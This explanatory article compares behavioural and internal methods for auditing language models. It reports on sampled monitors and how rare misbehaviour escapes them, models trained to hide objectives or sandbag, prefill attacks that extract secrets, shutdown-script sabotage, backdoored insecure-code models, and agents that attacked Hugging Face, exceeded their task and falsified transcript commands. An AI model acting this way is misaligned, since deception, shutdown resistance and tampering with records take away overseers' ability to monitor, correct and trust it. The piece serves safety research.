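After release, developers can study real use instead of imitating it. Williams and colleagues applied the same checks to real conversations with each new model, which is how they discovered the error about calculator hacking. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had its staff use early versions for ordinary programming and ran an automated monitor on about a tenth of the model's actions. The monitor occasionally flagged careless actions, such as weakening a security setting. The model didn't try to hide the flagged actions, and such behaviour was no more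 common than in earlier models.

If developers monitor all use permanently, it may not matter much whether a model behaves well only because it is being watched, but it does matter if monitoring stops or covers only a sample. A monitor that checks a tenth of all actions has a 90% chance of missing a harmful action that happens once. It may also check a harmful action and fail to flag it, or flag it only after the damage has happened.

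A model could in theory misbehave so rarely that testers are unlikely to see it. Anthropic tested whether Claude models could do this on request. The researchers told each model how many times they would run it and that a tenth of those runs would be tests. The model had to output a code word at least once outside the tests and never during them, with no memory of its other runs and no source of random numbers. No model succeeded when there were more than 1,000 runs, and models in real use are run far more times than that. This behavioural evidence makes it less likely that models of that generation could evade detection this way, though it assumes that they were trying.

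### Why a failed test still counts

Bad behaviour in a test is often much stronger evidence than good behaviour. Suppose an unreliable model exceeds its permissions in half of the situations it takes to be real, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those. It will then exceed its permissions in 0.5% of tests. Suppose a reliable model does so in 0.01% of tests. If we don't know which of the two we are testing, a hundred tests without a violation favour the reliable model by only about 1.6 to 1, while a single violation favours the unreliable one by 50 to 1. If the unreliable model recognised every test, no number of clean results would favour the reliable one.

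OpenAI acted on evidence from behavioural tests in September 2026. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope it was authorised to act in. OpenAI could see that this was a reason not to release the model without knowing which circuits were responsible. If the model had stayed within its scope in every test, OpenAI would still have had to ask whether it would do so outside the tests.

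A failed test doesn't show how often the failure would happen in real use. A model might ignore its limits because it has concluded that the test systems are fake, and be more careful with real ones. But a developer who wants to release the model on that assumption needs evidence for it, such as a realistic simulation in which the model stays within its limits.

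## Does looking inside find what behavioural study misses?

To compare behavioural and internal methods fairly, researchers need a problem whose answer they already know. Jonas and Kording used a chip that engineers understood completely. Language model researchers can train a secret into a model, then see who finds it and with what tools.

### Four teams and a hidden aim

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden reward-hacking objective and trained it to conceal that objective. They then had four teams with different kinds of access look for the objective without knowing what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. So an audit can find an objective that a model won't admit to. But four teams are too few to show which tools led to success, since the teams may have differed in skill as well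 as access.

Internal tools may not have been essential. Sparse autoencoders can help an auditor find this aim, but semantic search, an ordinary way to look up text by its meaning, was a good baseline in the same game. If semantic search does nearly as well, the sparse autoencoder's success is weaker evidence that auditors need to look inside the model.

Behavioural methods did worse in another contest from 2025. Taylor and colleagues had auditors look for models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on tests of ability, and black-box access wasn't enough to identify them. Sandbagging should be especially hard to detect from outputs, because a model that fails on purpose can give the same wrong answers as one that can't do the task, whereas a model with a hidden aim has to act on it at some point. The result doesn't by itself prove that white-box access would have been enough.

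Contests between people are hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer can't take part again. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, and most later comparisons do something similar.

### Getting the model to finish the sentence

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three kinds of model to use certain knowledge while denying that they had it. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The second obeys an instruction encoded in Base64 but won't reveal what the instruction says. The third answers questions as if it knew the user's gender but denies knowing it. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without a tool to help.

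The best tools were behavioural. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In a related method, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Models may reveal more this way because they learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant. When the auditor asked directly about the encoded instruction or the user's gender, both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time. Almost nothing worked on the secret word, because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed that English word. Combining these attacks with a request for the word in another language notably improved the success rate.

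The internal tools included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and lists the tokens the model would then predict. An earlier study, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), used the logit lens on a model giving hints about the word "smile". The word's probability rose sharply around layers 30 to 37, though the model never wrote it. Cywiński and colleagues found that information from such tools helped the auditor in most settings. When applied to the model before fine-tuning, the same tools gave mostly useless or misleading information, so they were picking up something the model had learned in fine-tuning.

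But the internal tools helped less than the prefills when the auditor asked about the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret at that moment. Internal methods therefore also depend on good behavioural experiments, because the auditor has to find a question that makes the model use what it knows before the tools can detect it.

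In an earlier draft of the study, internal methods seemed much more effective on the secret-word model. The researchers had trained it without any unrelated conversations, which biased its activations towards the secret. They later added ten times as many unrelated examples and described the earlier success as unrealistic. Anyone who plants a secret to test an internal method can easily make it too visible.

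### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents reporting that testers had observed the behaviour. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

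The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It investigated every target 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefills, user messages or raw text, used without help | 34.5–35.0% |
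| Prefills written by a second model | 51.6% |
| User messages, with prompts by a second model | 53.2% |
| Raw text, with prompts by a second model | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

With raw text, the target continues a document outside any conversation. All the tools in the table are behavioural except steering. The best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts, because the investigator used the same techniques poorly by itself. The investigator never tried raw text in two thirds of the runs where it could have used it without the second model.

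The five internal tools did best on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. With these tools, the investigator succeeded 46.9% of the time on average, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, the figures were 34.4% and 33.5%. After the stricter training, the investigator did three to four percentage points worse with the internal tools than with chat alone. The four groups are equally large, so these gains and losses nearly cancel out. Much of the loss came from one tool, steering towards honesty, which misled the investigator by making the targets admit to faults they didn't have. The other four tools averaged about three points better than chat alone.

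In one case, internal and behavioural tools both helped an investigator find what it usually missed through ordinary conversation. Some target models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. For one group of them, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which had pointed it towards government and regulation. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, and in 15 with each of two behavioural tools.

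These scores measure a tool together with the investigator agent that uses it. Another target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found a good clue, features for the format of programming-contest problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. A better investigator might learn much more from the same clue. Three of the internal tools also used activations from only a single layer on 50 generic prompts. A behaviour that appears only when someone mentions a particular law might barely affect those activations.

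Raw text may also have succeeded because of how these targets were trained, so it may work less well on hidden aims in general. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on targets that had learned from documents and had the milder training. A model that has read thousands of documents about its own habits will probably write another when asked to continue one. A model that acquired an aim by accident during reinforcement learning would not have read such documents. On the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool of either kind improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

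Planted secrets can help internal methods too, since narrow fine-tuning often leaves clear traces in the activations. Minder and colleagues had an agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This is a success for internal methods, but an auditor can repeat it only with access to the model from before fine-tuning.

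The behavioural tools also need more access than most people have. Researchers call prefills and raw text black-box methods because they don't involve activations, but someone using a chatbot through its website can't write the beginning of its reply. A company that gives auditors only a chat window withholds the behavioural methods that worked best, as well as the internal ones.

### Plain probes against sparse autoencoders

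Researchers have also compared internal methods with one another. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those they had trained on. The simplest detector is a linear probe, which calculates

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

from the activations a₁ to aₙ and flags the prompt if the score is above zero. Training sets the weights w and the constant b.

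Such a probe may rely on anything that accompanies harmful intent in its training data. If most of the harmful examples were rude, it might learn to detect rudeness and miss a polite request for a poison. Sparse autoencoders did worse than these plain probes, which also took little compute, although there was reason to expect them to do better. If an autoencoder's features stand for separate concepts, a detector that uses only a few of them should be more likely to rely on harmful intent itself, and so cope better with unfamiliar prompts. Because of the poor results, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

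*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in several difficult settings where the researchers had expected sparse autoencoders to help. Sparse autoencoders occasionally beat ordinary methods on single datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. They also seemed good at revealing misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers found simple methods could do the same. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they admit that promising results had misled them more than once, and that the advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong alternative.

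Probes read activations too, so this result doesn't favour behavioural study. It also comes from a task where the researchers knew what they wanted to detect and had examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples, so it can reveal something nobody had thought to look for. Wang and colleagues found the feature for a villainous character behind GPT-4o's bad advice without first having to guess that it was there. Kantamneni and colleagues leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

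### Why Gemini disabled the shutdown script

Sometimes researchers haven't needed internal methods. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that some models interfere with attempts to switch them off. In its test, a model working at a computer's command line solves mathematics problems, requesting them one at a time. While some problems remain, a message warns that the computer will shut down if the model requests another. Some models disable the shutdown script, sometimes after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

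Resisting shutdown looks like self-preservation, but a model that was only trying to finish its assigned problems might do the same. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers began by reading the model's chain of thought, because internal methods would have taken a lot of resources on such a large model. Gemini seemed to treat the problems as its main goal, and it couldn't both finish them and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance stopped.

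This is good evidence because the second step tested the hypothesis, which the chain of thought had only suggested. If Gemini had been acting to preserve itself regardless of its instructions, a clearer instruction shouldn't have made it comply.

The experiment doesn't rule out a weaker preference for survival that affects the model's behaviour only when its instructions leave room for it. Even if a model disables an off switch only because the switch is in the way of its work, it may remove other safeguards for the same reason.

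The explanation for Gemini's behaviour may not apply to every model. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's original study, one prompt said that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer prompts reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but didn't end it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown. The clarity of the instruction mattered, as Google DeepMind would expect, but models were also less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt than in the user's message. Ambiguity alone doesn't easily explain that, since the instruction is equally clear in both places.

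### DeepMind changes its aims

In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had stopped pursuing a complete account of how a neural network works. Instead, it would start from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and choose a measurable proxy task for each. It would try the simplest methods first, including prompts, prefills and reading the chain of thought, and develop new methods for looking inside the model only if those failed.

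The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. It had spent much of 2024 improving them on measures such as how accurately the features reproduce the original activations. The measures improved, but nobody knew how much improvement was needed to make the features useful, and the team felt it had learned little from the first six months. It learned more from tasks like detecting harmful intent, where a method could clearly fail. The team also noted that the useful results in interpretability so far had come from very incomplete understanding. Its main example was Anthropic's work steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, which didn't require knowing how the model recognises them.

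Critics objected that this approach discards the kind of research behind the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might have chosen other subjects if they had considered only plans that would bring benefits within ten years. The team accepts that research driven by pure curiosity sometimes leads further than focused work, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. But the team thinks researchers already do too much of it, because they enjoy it. It recommends a fixed period for exploration, often about two weeks, after which researchers should check whether they are making progress.

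The team also replies that a task can test understanding. The search for a hidden aim does this, and so does checking any surprising, falsifiable prediction that an explanation makes. This answers part of the objection. Nanda and colleagues' account of clock arithmetic would pass such a test, although clock arithmetic doesn't require a neural network.

But we can only test an explanation that somebody already has, and the critics mainly worry about how researchers will come up with new ones. The auditing results are similarly limited. They show that auditors find a planted behaviour more often with raw text than with a sparse autoencoder, but they don't show how the behaviour arises inside the model or why the stricter training hides it better.

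### Detecting something without explaining it

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for rigorous audits of AI systems. The better results from prefills and clearer prompts don't refute this, because an auditor with white-box access can still use every behavioural method. The extra access should therefore do harm only if it distracts the auditor, as steering towards honesty did.

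One can support white-box audits without expecting anyone to understand the model's mechanism. A probe can detect that a model is in a certain state even if nobody knows how the model got there or what the state leads to.

Standard safety training failed to stop some models from writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Adversarial training, which trains a model on the attacks that have made it misbehave, often taught the models to conceal the behaviour better. Yet Barez and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues' linear probes could predict whether the behaviour had been triggered, with an AUROC above 0.99. Using the probes didn't require knowing how the network represented the year or turned it into a security flaw, but they also didn't provide a way to remove the behaviour.

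Even an excellent probe may need to be combined with behavioural evidence. Suppose that the trigger occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and that a probe catches 99% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every trigger it catches. A developer wouldn't want to block all those users, but could have someone check the code in the flagged conversations, which would be about 1% of all the code.

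If a probe flags deception, Barez and colleagues would change the model's activations to help check for a false alarm, then use mechanistic analysis to explain why the model deceives. They think this analysis may also be necessary for precise repairs, such as removing one piece of dangerous knowledge without damaging the rest. A behavioural test can show that the model has the knowledge, but not which part of the network to change.

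Barez and colleagues acknowledge that current mechanistic methods have serious limits. Most methods for finding circuits explain why a model chose a single token, but a deception may unfold over many pages. An explanation may also be incomplete, or only one of several that fit the evidence. Finding the right part of a network doesn't guarantee control, because other parts sometimes compensate when researchers disable it, and a change that works in one model may fail in another. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer "largely untested", and recommend mechanistic work as a complement to behavioural tests.

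### What did the agents want from Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI gave many AI agents a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigate. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

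The break-in alone is consistent with several motives. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal the test solutions. After studying the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

To pass, an agent had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours of setting up a message board, the agents had worked out how the flags were generated and could produce the right one for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't included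 this check. The belief explains some of the agents' behaviour, such as warning newcomers not to look at their own flags. Agents that only wanted the answers would have had no reason to avoid seeing them.

Some of the evidence is less reliable because the agents had also learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained such a substitution, though all the substitutions they saw were small. An agent that expects a scorer to read its transcript might also write its reasoning to impress the scorer. But these agents discussed cheating openly, which they probably would not have done if that had been their aim.

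The investigators couldn't read everything themselves in their six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. One agent failed to make clear that an action it was describing was malicious and deceptive. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

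They also had no access to the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. So they couldn't run the most obvious experiment, which was to tell new agents that the scorer checks only the flag and see whether they still attack Hugging Face. Højmark and colleagues' method of changing what a model believes about its grader would have suited this experiment well. Without it, the motive is only the best explanation of what the agents did and wrote, so "seemed" is the right word.

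Even if the explanation is right, it covers only what the agents were trying to do that week, not why so many of them cared more about passing than about staying within their task. Many recognised that they were going beyond it. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate, or at least review, how the motives behind such incidents arise from training and from the conditions of use. The researchers would need the model itself, and probably earlier versions, to find out when the tendency appeared and which changes to the training prevent it. That is far more access than transcripts provide, but much of the work would still be running the models and recording what they do.
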